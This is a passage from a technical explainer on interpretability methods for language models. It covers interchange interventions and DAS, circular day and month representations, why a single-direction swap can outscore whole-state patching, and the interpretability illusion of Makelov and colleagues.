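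Even when this swap lands off the circle, later layers may still recover the right day. If they use only the angle and pick the nearest day, the swap gives the source's day for 14 of the 42 ordered pairs of different days, an IIA of 0.33. Swapping the vertical coordinate instead exactly exchanges Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday and Thursday with Friday, because the days in each pair differ only vertically. No direction is exact for more than six of the 42 ordered pairs, but a researcher who trained only on Tuesdays and Sundays would find one that worked every time for that pair.

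Real models arrange days roughly like this. Engels and colleagues found circles of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping the features of sparse autoencoders. They then tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143.

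To test whether the models used the circles, they took the five directions along which the states at the day's token varied most and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They moved the state to the new day's ideal point on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as patching the whole state did. They also moved Mistral's state to a grid of points inside and outside the circle, and the answers suggested that the model reads the day from the angle. An angle depends on both coordinates, so this is direct evidence against the day being represented along a single line.

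Unlike an ordinary swap, the intervention uses the source only for the identity of the new day and erases the rest of the base state by averaging it out. Engels and colleagues did this because the model might also represent the day along other directions and use them as a backup. The method usually did better than swapping all five directions and leaving the rest alone. Since those five directions contain the circle, the averaging may be the reason. The experiment shows that the circle is enough to represent the day, but not that swapping the circle alone would override the other information in the state.

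Later work has changed our understanding of what the circles do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model was always right when the answer fell within the same calendar year, but its accuracy dropped to 55% when the count went past December. If the model added months by rotating around a circle, the step from December to January would be no harder than any other.

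Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find where the model combines its inputs, training a separate subspace for each quantity at the last token. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping eight dimensions transferred the starting day with an IIA of 98.7% and the starting month with 93.4%. For hours of the day, swapping 16 dimensions gave 94.0%. They tried every rank from 1 up to these limits, and the largest usually did best, so eight may not be the number the model needs. At the last token, they reliably found a circle only around layers 22 to 25, although a swap could already transfer the answer right after the layer-18 MLP.

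The model seems to add ordinary numbers instead. August is the eighth month, so "six months after August" becomes 8 + 6 = 14, which later layers turn into February. When Feucht and colleagues swapped the relevant subspace from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14.

The sum has its own set of circles, which track its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and some larger numbers. Only the remainder after division by 2 could fit on a single line, because it has just two values, one for even sums and one for odd. The circle of days is still present at the day's token, and Engels and colleagues' interventions there may well work as they reported. But their view of the circle as the basic unit of these computations looks too strong, at least for Llama-3.1-8B.

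### Is any known feature non-linear?

A feature can be called linear if a single direction holds it, or if a linear subspace with more dimensions does. No single direction holds the days of the week, but a plane does, and swapping the whole plane can transfer the day. A feature is non-linear in a stronger sense if no linear subspace can isolate it.

Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper on computational explanation describes an example in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. With invented numbers, a network might add 10a for the symbol A in first place and 1a for A in second place, where a is A's direction. The component along a is then 11 for the sequence AA, 10 if only the first symbol is A, and 1 if only the second is. Swapping along a therefore transfers whether A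 is in first place and whether it is in second place together. Transferring only the first would require separating the tens from the units, which no linear projection can do.

Geiger and colleagues wrote that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable non-linearly, and that still appears to be right. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026) lists circles and spirals as counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features lie along directions, but these shapes can fit inside small linear subspaces. The survey's concentric example comes from recurrent networks. A closer candidate is a representation of the word "an" in GPT2-Large that depends on affinity to central points, but the survey's list includes representations that researchers only measured as well as ones they changed. *Understanding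 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also calls the strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well.

The lack of a counterexample is weaker evidence than it may seem, because studies that search only for linear variables will not find others. Geiger and colleagues note that a body of work on topics from arithmetic to syntax assumes that linear transformations can reveal the relevant variables. But if a study allows unrestricted non-linear maps, almost any hypothesis can be made to fit.

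### One line for many inputs

The multilingual syntax study gives some of the best evidence that a single direction can work across very different inputs. Boguraev and colleagues wrote sentence templates for verb agreement in twelve languages ("The man near the cabinet is", "The men near the cabinet are"). They also wrote templates for pronoun gender in thirteen languages ("James lied because he") and for displaced objects in seven. They trained each direction in one language and tested it on 100 new sentence pairs in each of the others.

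They compared this transfer with two controls. One kept the sentences but scored the swap on arbitrary words, such as *dog* and *give* in place of *is* and *are*. The other applied the direction to a different construction. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than both controls in all four models. Agreement directions also worked on verbs absent from training, such as *has* and *have*, so they did not depend on particular words. The evidence is weaker for displaced objects, because the effect on new words was mostly not significantly larger than the effect on arbitrary ones.

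For agreement, the odds measure fell by 0.43 to 0.58, depending on the position of the swap, for each standard deviation of syntactic distance between two languages. For displaced objects, it fell by 0.54 to 1.04. The languages may use directions that are close but not identical, or share a direction that matters less in some of them. The study used only one-dimensional subspaces, so it didn't measure how much of each feature lies outside them.

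An alignment can score well on average and still fail completely on some inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find these inputs. The method links two inputs if swapping both ways between them gives the predicted outputs, then looks for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. It then trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. This step matters because, after seeing where an alignment worked, it is easy to find a group where it works.

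They first tried this on a version of GPT2-small fine-tuned to evaluate "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are comparisons between tokens. DAS found a site that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of 0.78. The groups differed in whether "p and q" was true. When "p and q" is false, the answer is r, so a site that holds only r looks like one that holds the answer.

The score of 0.78 is about what this explanation predicts. After a perfect swap of r alone, the output is "(p and q) or r", with p and q from the base run and r from the source run. It matches the source's answer whenever the source's r is true, which happens half the time. When r is false, it matches only if "p and q" has the same truth value in both runs. If p, q and r are independent and each true half the time, that probability is 5/8, so the expected IIA is 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8, or about 0.81. The direction that seemed to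 hold a noisy copy of the answer therefore probably holds a fairly clean copy of r.

Variation across inputs affects whole-state patching too. In another experiment, Gemma-2-2B read ten short statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. Li and colleagues tested whether the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed the test in both directions. The hypothesis held near the start and at the end of the list but mostly failed in the middle. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features picked out new inputs on which the IIA was 98%.

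In their third case, Li and colleagues trained MDAS to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. Overall IIA was only 14.3%, though it was about 98% for swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking cities. These high scores don't show that the subspace holds the language, because when both cities share a language the correct result is no change, and a swap that did nothing would also pass. They conclude that the subspace fails to carry the language from one group to another.

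### The same number in both runs

A direction can be right for every input even though its values mean different things in different runs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* discusses a clear example, a model trained on records of the board game Othello. In 2023, researchers trained linear probes to tell whether a square held a black or a white disc, and the probes were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move reached 99% accuracy.

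The difference would affect what a swap transfers. Suppose a square holds a black disc in the source run and White is about to move, so the model represents the disc as "opponent's disc". If Black is about to move in the base run, "opponent's disc" means a white disc there, and a researcher who meant to transfer "black" would have transferred "white". The swap would work as intended whenever the same colour was about to move in both runs. An IIA computed for black and white could therefore suggest partial success, even though the feature the model uses, whether the disc is the opponent's, would transfer perfectly.

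Feucht and colleagues met a similar problem with weekdays. When they swapped weekday sums into addition prompts, the answers were consistently four higher than they would be if Monday counted as 1, for example 10 instead of 6. Correcting for this shift worked reasonably well when they swapped in the other direction, but a related steering experiment gave the most consistent results when they counted Saturday as 0. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. Without the correction, the swap would have looked like a failure even though it had a regular effect.

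The multilingual study avoids most of this problem because the base and source sentences in each test pair are in the same language. As an invented example, suppose singular and plural have values of −3 and 3 along a direction in English, but 1 and 7 along the same direction in Italian. A swap between two Italian sentences would work perfectly with a direction trained on English. But swapping the value from an English plural into an Italian singular would move the Italian state only from 1 to 3, which is still closer to the Italian singular than to the Italian plural. Transfer between languages in this study therefore shows that they share a direction, but not that they share values along it.

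### The site and the moment of use

Information about a feature moves through the model, so a direction that works at one layer and position may do nothing a few layers later. Boguraev and colleagues found that swaps in early layers had the most effect at early words such as the subject. The effect then moved to words in the middle of the sentence and, in late layers, to the last position before the predicted word. For their statistical comparisons, they used the strongest effect across all layers at each position. A study of only one layer and one position could easily have missed most of the effect.

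In the questions about days and months, a feature also stops being swappable after the model uses it. Feucht and colleagues found that whole-state patching at the starting day's own token stopped working after layers 15 to 17. By then, the number of days to add had reached the last token. Patching that token in layer 15 changed the number without changing the starting day in 81% of cases. The layer-18 MLP then combined the number with the starting day. Right after that MLP, the IIA for the starting month at the last token fell by about 80 points, and the answer became swappable instead. A failed swap of the starting month in layer 20 would therefore be weak evidence that the model had not used it in layer 18.

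### What a failed swap leaves open

A one-dimensional swap works as predicted only if all five assumptions hold and training has found the right direction. If the swap fails, at least one of these conditions is not met, but the failure alone doesn't identify which one, and the feature may still be present.

Sometimes an intervention fails because the direction or plane was fitted badly. Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to Mistral's states in layer 8 and used it to change the day in layer 6. This had practically no effect, with an average logit difference of 0.03, where a successful change makes it clearly negative. A plane they had found in layer 8 with a sparse autoencoder gave −2.32 in layer 6, so the day was evidently represented in that layer even though the intervention with the circle had failed.

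Even a much larger subspace can fail to isolate information that the model must have. Feucht and colleagues tested plain addition using only sums that the model answered correctly, so it must have had access to both numbers. Yet just before the layer-18 MLP, the best subspaces of 15 or 16 dimensions transferred either number with an IIA of only 62–64%. The researchers suggest that the model has already partly fused the two numbers by then.

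A model can also represent a feature without using it for the task. GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months. Since GPT-2 can't do these calculations, no swap could show that it uses the circles for them.

The researcher may also have looked for the wrong variable. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. DAS subspaces for two crude variables, the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, scored higher in every reported layer than subspaces for the lengths converted to a common unit. The converted lengths are the natural variables to test, and their subspaces did score above chance. Each variable's subspace had 512 dimensions,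 so the gap did not come from restricting the swap to a single direction. Someone who tested only the converted lengths might have blamed the modest score on a non-linear code or a poor choice of layer.

A researcher with this many possible excuses can always explain away a failure. The survey raises this problem for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds only that some features are linear, so there is always another feature, layer or model to try. It proposes tying every claim to a particular model, site, definition of the feature and set of inputs. A failed swap can then count against that claim, even if it cannot show that the feature is absent from the model.

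## Why can one direction change the output more than the whole state does?

In published results, swapping only the component along d often changes the output more than patching the whole state does. This is surprising because whole-state patching replaces that component too. A larger effect is usually taken as stronger evidence that a method has found the feature.

### Two scores that look too high

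Arora and colleagues built most of their 29 grammatical tasks from SyntaxGym, an existing set of grammar tests. Each task uses pairs of sentences that differ in whatever determines the next word. For example, "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with *any*, while the same sentence with *The* instead of *No* should continue with *some*. The researchers tested seven ways of finding a direction in Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A method's score is its log odds effect in the best region of the sentence at each layer, averaged over layers. An appendix gives the same score for whole-state patching. The averages for the one-billion-parameter model were as follows.

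| Method | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Whole-state patching | 4.23 | 4.29 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means (two clusters, no labels) | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Principal component analysis | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Across the nine model sizes, the DAS score is a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, but the gap varies a lot between tasks. In the one-billion-parameter model, DAS scored 6.62 against 5.51 on one agreement task, and 22.09 against 3.20 on sentences such as "While the students dressed the comedian who told bad jokes", where a comma after *dressed* decides the next word. The oddest result came from sentences with a displaced object inside several layers of embedding. The model preferred the right word only 54% of the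 time, so there was hardly any behaviour to explain, yet DAS scored 5.79 while whole-state patching scored 0.57.

Arora and colleagues suspected that DAS owed much of its lead to seeing the model's outputs during training. To test this, they replaced the correct words with arbitrary ones, *dog* and *give*, and measured how well each method could make the model produce them. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on this control. After this subtraction, DAS lost about two thirds of its score in the table and fell below both the probe and whole-state patching. DAS also found effects in a model that had only just begun training from random weights.

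The other puzzling score comes from the sentiment study, in which Tigges and colleagues trained a direction on the adjective in prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". In Pythia-1.4b, swapping along this direction moved the model's preference between positive and negative words by 109.8% of the gap between the two runs. The probe's direction moved it by 71.1%, and a random one by 0.4%. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the code made the swap at every token position of a layer. Patching the whole state at all those positions reproduces the source run, so it scores exactly 100%.

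Other results also support the sentiment direction. On real film reviews, the same DAS direction reached 47.0% and reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of pairs. In a larger model, deleting a DAS direction at every token and layer cut accuracy on reviews from 100% to 62% (chance is 50%), while deleting random directions had almost no effect. Tigges and colleagues also warned that DAS might overfit or push states outside their normal range. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether one direction fully captures sentiment and examines how the representation varies with how the sentiment is used.

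### Reading and writing along the same line

The explanation that Tanyel and Ayvaz give starts from the swap's double use of d, as a probe and as a displacement. Write Δ for the difference between the two states, h_s − h_b, and w for the gradient of the log odds with respect to the state. To first order, meaning that we ignore curvature, moving the state by a vector v changes the log odds by w · v. Whole-state patching moves the state by Δ, and the swap moves it by d (d · Δ), so their effects are

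whole state: w · Δ

swap along d: (w · d)(d · Δ)

The factor d · Δ is largest when d points along Δ, and w · d is largest when d points along w. Their product is largest when d points halfway between Δ and w.

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The source run differs from the base run only in the first coordinate, by 1, so Δ = (1, 0). The output depends equally on both coordinates, so w = (1, 1).

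| Intervention | Movement of the state | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Swap along Δ, d = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Swap along w, d = (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Swap halfway between, d = (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.207 |
| Swap at right angles to the last, d = (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.207 |

The halfway swap moves the state a distance of 0.92, compared with 1 for whole-state patching. It has a larger effect because it moves the second coordinate by 0.35, even though that coordinate has the same value in the base and source runs. Swapping the remaining direction as well would move the coordinate back, which produces the −0.207. The rest of the state appears to oppose the feature only because the swap has moved the state to a point the source run never reached, not because it contains a separate opposing mechanism.

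For a whole set of pairs, the same products go into one matrix:

M = the average over pairs of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ)

The mean effect of a swap along d is dᵀMd, and the mean effect of whole-state patching is the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries. In the example, M has rows (1, ½) and (½, 0), so its trace is 1. Its eigenvalues solve λ² − λ − ¼ = 0, which gives (1 ± √2)/2, or 1.207 and −0.207. No single direction can have a mean effect above the largest eigenvalue or below the smallest, and every value in between belongs to some direction.

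If we divide the state into mutually orthogonal directions, their effects add up to the trace, whichever directions we choose. One direction therefore has a larger effect than the whole state exactly when the others together move the output the opposite way. This follows from the geometry of changes and gradients, and it gives no reason to think that the direction with the larger effect is a purer version of the feature.

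Swapping the whole state can even have zero effect. If w is (0, 1), the output does not depend on the only coordinate that differs between the runs, but swapping the direction halfway between w and Δ still changes the log odds by ½. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an illusion of this form.

### One angle sets the maximum

At the readout, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, so we can work out how far the effect of swapping one direction can exceed that of swapping the whole state. If every pair in a task contrasts the same two answers, such as *great* and *terrible*, the gradients for all pairs point in almost exactly the same direction.

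Let θ be the angle between this shared gradient w and the average change m, with the signs chosen so that swaps in opposite directions don't cancel. For a direction d in the plane of w and m, at an angle φ from m towards w, the effect is

|w||m| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½ |w||m| (cos θ + cos(2φ − θ))

This is largest at φ = θ/2, where it equals ½|w||m|(1 + cos θ). Tilting d out of the plane only weakens it, because the part outside the plane contributes nothing and uses up some of d's length. Whole-state patching has the effect |w||m| cos θ, so the largest possible ratio of part to whole is

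½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45 degrees the ratio is 1.21, as in the example, and at 60 degrees it is 1.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured θ in thirteen models and found a median of 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. At that angle, the change's component along the gradient, the direction that affects the choice between the two answers, is only 18% of its length, so a swap can move the state much further along the gradient than the source run does.

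The formula also gives a ratio of exactly 1 when d points along either the average change or the gradient. A difference-of-means direction should therefore match whole-state patching, and a direction can exceed it only by mixing the average change with the gradient. In GPT2-small, the DAS direction for sentiment is about 30 degrees from the simpler directions. We would expect a tilt like this from a method that mixes in the gradient, but the cosine alone doesn't show which way the direction tilts.

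When the pairs have many different answers, one direction need not change the output more than the whole state does. Suppose the change and gradient both lie along the first axis for one pair and along the second for another. Then M is half the identity matrix, its trace is 1, and no single direction gives more than ½. Something similar happened in a task where the model has to name one of two people, with names drawn from a list of twenty. With one direction, DAS reached a median of only 0.15 to 0.23 T per model, although it exceeded T when it could swap sixteen dimensions.

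### What the loss rewards

The model and the inputs limit the possible effects, and the training objective determines where within those limits a method ends up. The usual DAS loss is cross-entropy. If the source run gives *are* a probability of 0.75, as in the earlier example, a swap that reproduced the source run perfectly would have a loss of 0.29. A swap that raised the probability to 0.95 would have a loss of only 0.05, so training pushes the swap toward overshooting the source run.

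Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective *effect-seeking* if it keeps rewarding larger effects. Cross-entropy rewards them until the probability is close to one. Tigges and colleagues trained their sentiment direction on the difference between two raw scores, which has no upper limit. A *target-aimed* objective, such as the squared error (e − T)², is lowest when the swap's effect on a pair, e, equals a chosen value, T. The objectives behind probes and differences of means are *representation-only* because they ignore the swap's effect.

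CDAS, which Bao and colleagues (2026) proposed for steering models, makes a related change to the objective. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, CDAS keeps the swap but replaces the loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-word probabilities of the modified run and those of the source run, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the source run gives *are* a probability of 0.75, a modified run that gives it 0.95 now has a higher loss than one that gives it 0.75. Bao and colleagues argue that objectives which maximise a word's probability make steering prone to overfitting. Their loss gives a weaker training signal, but one closer to what the model would do on the source input.

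### Changing only the loss

To test how much the objective matters, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS at the readout with several losses, starting from the same random directions each time. They used 90 tasks from published sources and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The readout is convenient for this comparison because patching the whole state there has an effect of exactly T.

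In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction had an effect reliably above T. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of them, and its median effect across all tasks ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 T, depending on the model. When DAS was trained with squared error to match T, its effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%. With the CDAS loss, the median effect for each model was between 0.91 and 1.06 T, though individual tasks ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 T. Ten times as much training barely changed the cross-entropy results, so stopping training too early does not explain the overshoot.

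The results of these tests fit the geometry well. The angle θ, measured on the training pairs before any direction was trained, predicted the largest achievable effect with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6% per model, excluding one model discussed below. The trained directions were also close to the top eigenvector of M, with median cosines of 0.89 to 0.98.

Most of the failures also fit this account. Of the 28 cases where cross-entropy did not exceed T, 27 came from tasks in which the base sentence always called for *ever*. The models initially gave *ever* a probability of only about 0.003 to 0.006. Lowering it further would have raised the log odds a lot but freed almost no probability for the other word, so the cross-entropy loss would barely have fallen.

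Matching T under the squared error doesn't show that a direction is the feature either, because the loss trains the direction to match T. In the two-coordinate example, the direction of the change and the direction of the gradient both match the whole-state effect exactly, even though they are 45 degrees apart. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a great many directions will have the right effect.

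IIA doesn't measure how far a swap overshoots, but it can show some of the difference. In about half the cases where cross-entropy DAS exceeded T, it also got significantly more test pairs right than whole-state patching.

The excess could also come from a change of noun. In the number-agreement tasks of *CausalGym*, the two subjects can differ in the noun as well as its number, for instance *senators* and *minister*. If changing the noun shifted the verb prediction in the opposite direction from changing the number, it would weaken the effect of whole-state patching, while DAS could avoid this by filtering the noun out. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed. DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task, by about as much as before, and changing only the noun had no effect on average. They acknowledge that these pairs can't separate grammatical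 number from other properties of plural word forms.

Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess. On tasks about the attributes of cities and other entities, DAS still exceeded T in 223 of 224 cases with prompts it had not seen in training, because a push that works for every city also works for a new one. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction, but mostly because no direction could exceed T on those sentences.

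Larger models leave more room for overshoot. In the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the maximum effect relative to T grew by a median of 24 to 41% per task from the smallest to the largest of three model sizes, and the DAS effect grew by 16 to 29%. The growth was uneven, with almost none on the tasks about entities in Qwen2.5 and Llama.

### Inside the model

Most studies make the swap at a single word in a middle layer. That site usually holds only part of the difference between the inputs, so the effect of whole-state patching varies and has to be measured at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six models of up to one billion parameters, at the last token of every sentence region in every second layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, by a median of 0.14 T.

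Which method has the larger effect can vary within a sentence. In one of their examples, run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the base version of a film review reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At the adjective in layer 2, whole-state patching gave 0.50 T and DAS gave 0.31 T. At the verb in layer 10, whole-state patching gave about 0.1 T and DAS gave 0.86 T. A map based on DAS alone would show the verb in layer 10 as one of the main places where the model handles sentiment.

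Patching the whole state at one word could understate a site's effect if a second word must change too. The researchers therefore also patched each site together with one other region, measured how much the site added, and kept the better of the two results. DAS still scored significantly higher at 15,998 sites.

At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect and whole-state patching did not, even with this help. Most of these DAS effects are small. Half of them are no larger than about 0.04 T, and only one in ten reaches 0.43 T. A researcher who reports only whether a swap had a significant effect would still count every one of these sites as a place where the model keeps the feature.

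DAS might succeed at such a site by isolating one of two features with opposite effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz counter that the output receives only the net effect, which is close to zero. This shows that the model passes little on from these sites for these inputs, but it does not quite rule out that the model computes two real quantities there that cancel. The rebuilt number-agreement pairs are better evidence against the cancellation explanation, since DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at nearly all sites on those too.

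Inside the model, the choice of target for the loss matters. A squared error with T as its target still overshot whole-state patching, by a median of 0.09 T, compared with 0.11 T for cross-entropy. That loss is lowest when the intervention produces the whole effect, even at a site that contributes only a tenth of it. The CDAS loss has the same problem because its target is the source run's final output, and it produced effects at 3,720 sites where whole-state patching had none. When the target of the squared error was the whole-state effect of the site itself, DAS produced an effect close to it.

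An untrained direction can also change the output more than the whole state does. In most tasks, the difference of means and the average gradient each gave roughly the whole-state effect when summed over sites (0.88 and 0.93 times its size). The direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times the whole-state effect.

### How a swap can raise attention

Much of the excess inside the model comes from a change in attention weights. An attention head at the last position gives each earlier position a score, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. Each position's weight determines how much of its information the head copies to the last position.

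Suppose a head gives the verb a weight of 0.01. For the weight to reach 0.5, the odds have to rise from 1:99 to 1:1, so the score has to rise by ln 99, or about 4.6. Let a be the gradient of the score with respect to the state at the verb, and let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states there. Whole-state patching changes the score by a · Δ. If the score doesn't depend on whatever differs between the two inputs, a · Δ is zero and the weight stays at 0.01.

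A swap along d changes the score by (a · d)(d · Δ), the same product as before with a in place of w. When a · Δ is zero, the best direction lies halfway between a and Δ and changes the score by ½|a||Δ|. If |a||Δ| is at least 9.2, this swap can make the head give half of its attention to a word it would otherwise ignore.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the role of later attention by repeating the swaps with all later attention weights held at their values from the base run. This removed 58% of the summed amount by which the DAS effect exceeded the whole-state effect, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. At the 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no effect, holding attention fixed removed 75% of the DAS effect.

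In the film review, the effect of DAS at the verb in layer 10 fell from 0.86 to 0.09 T, about the same as whole-state patching. The swap there was also one-sided. In the training run that the researchers examined closely, it raised attention to the verb when the source review was negative, but when the source was positive it lowered attention and moved the answer by only 0.03 T. A direction that held the review's sentiment should have worked with either source.

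The share of the effect that depends on attention varies by task. Holding attention fixed removed 57 to 72% of the DAS effect in tasks with displaced objects or words like *any*, and 16 to 26% in agreement tasks (ranges of per-model medians). When the swap is made at the readout, holding attention fixed removes none of the effect, because no attention layer follows.

### The published scores again

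Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the released *CausalGym* code, which passes the token positions of the base and source sentences in the wrong order. The error has no effect in the ten tasks where the positions are the same, but in the other 19, some swaps read the wrong token.

They reran those 19 tasks on the five smallest models with the order corrected. The difference of means had reached 0.58 to 0.78 of the whole-state score. It now reached 0.96 to 0.98, and the probes reached 0.96 to 1.00. The theory predicts this for a direction along the average change. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching, and higher than every other method on all 19 tasks. The ordering error therefore exaggerated DAS's lead over the simpler methods, but it doesn't explain why DAS scores higher than whole-state patching.

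The correction changes how the ranking reads. With it applied, probes and differences of means recover nearly all of the whole state's effect, while DAS exceeds it. When the researchers rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models, essentially all of the gap between DAS and whole-state patching at the sites where DAS did best was effect beyond that of the whole state.

Some of Arora and colleagues' conclusions from their maps still hold. They traced the negation in the sentences with *No* and *The* from the first word to *that*, then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching shows the same path in the rebuilt map of the one-billion-parameter model. But DAS also gives an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T at the first word from layer 6 onwards, where whole-state patching gives at most 0.06 T. Holding attention fixed removes at least 97% of the DAS effect there.

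The published sentiment score of 109.8% is less puzzling, because the direction may not exceed the whole state at all. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code in Pythia-1.4b and got 114.7%, with a 95% band from 85.0 to 137.4%, which includes both 109.8% and 100%. The band is wide because there are fewer than 30 test prompts and because the published figure is the best result over all layers. The direction was also trained only at the adjective, while the score comes from swapping at every position, so training never optimized the effect that the score measures.

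Six of the seven models in the rerun had bands that included 100%, and the seventh model's band was below it. The least certain of the six results is Pythia-410m's 198.8%. Its band includes 100% only because of a correction for the small number of prompts, and the researchers chose the form of the band after seeing their first result for that model.

### Where the first-order account breaks down

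The formulas with w and M assume that the output is a linear function of the state between the two runs. This is a good approximation at the readout, where the median difference between the trace of M and T was 0.05 to 3.8% of T, depending on the model, again with one exception.

The exception is Gemma-2-9B, which squashes each final score o to 30 tanh(o/30), so that no score can exceed 30. The largest measured effect exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of the model's 71 tasks. When the researchers removed only the squashing, the effect did not exceed the predicted maximum in any task.

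The approximation is much worse inside the model. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, and holding attention fixed removed 85% of DAS's effect there. This makes sense because the softmax that sets attention weights is far from linear. The theory ranks sites by their excess only moderately well, with a mean rank correlation of 0.62. On the entity tasks the correlation was 0.32, and the layer number alone did better. The formula for attention scores explains how a swap can raise attention, but it predicted where this would happen no better than simple measures such as the size of the change.

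These failures don't affect the site counts, which compare two measured effects and use none of the formulas. But the reference, whole-state patching at one or two regions, misses any effect that needs three regions to change together or that travels only through the earlier tokens of a region. The detailed maps cover models of up to one billion parameters, though the pattern looked similar for three tasks mapped in four models of seven to nine billion. None of the models were instruction-tuned, so the size of the excess in chat models is unknown.

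## Can a swap succeed through a path the model does not normally use?

Swapping a learned direction changes the output at thousands of the sites that Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped, although patching the whole state does not. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described one way this can happen. The two runs may differ along a direction that later layers ignore, and a swap can turn that difference into a change along a second direction, which affects the output but does not vary with ordinary inputs. The output then changes as predicted, but through a path the model does not use in an ordinary run. They called this an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied the following year that it was not an illusion.

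### Two directions combined into one

According to the first-order formula, a swap along d has an effect only if the runs differ along d and moving the state along d changes the output. The part of the state that differs between the runs need not be the part that affects the output.

Let n be a unit vector in the null space of everything downstream, so that moving the state along n never changes the output, and let the source and base runs differ by δ along n. Let r be a dormant direction orthogonal to n. The two runs have the same value along r, but moving the state along r would change the output. Swapping along either n or r has no effect on the output, because n has no effect on later layers and the runs already match along r.

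Now mix them, with d = n cos α + r sin α. The runs differ along d by δ cos α, and the swap adds that much of d to the base state. This moves the state along r by

δ cos α sin α

which is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals δ/2. Half of a difference that had no bearing on the output has become a push that does. Since the DAS loss depends only on the output, training has no reason to avoid this mixture.

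### A network with three hidden values

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the argument with a network that copies its input. It multiplies a number x by the input weights (1, 0, 1) to get the hidden state (x, 0, x), then takes the dot product with the output weights (0, 2, 1), which gives x. The first hidden value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, because its output weight is zero. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. The third carries x to the output.

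Swapping from a run on 5 into a run on 1 has these effects:

| Direction | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

The base and source states have projections of 0.71 and 3.54 onto (1, 1, 0)/√2. The swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state, which is the difference of 2.83 times the direction. The third hidden value is still 1, as in the base run, and the other 4 units of output come from the second hidden value, which is zero on every input without the swap. For any base x and source x′, the new state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′, so the direction has an IIA of 100%.

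Whole-state patching also gives 5, so comparing the two effect sizes does not reveal the illusion here. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the illusion is defined by how the effect arises, and that the effect can be any size.

In the last row of the table, swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers the output by 4, as much as swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises it. One could therefore also say that the first two hidden values contain two copies of the input whose opposite effects always cancel, and that the swap changes only one copy.

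### Why MLP layers are a likely place

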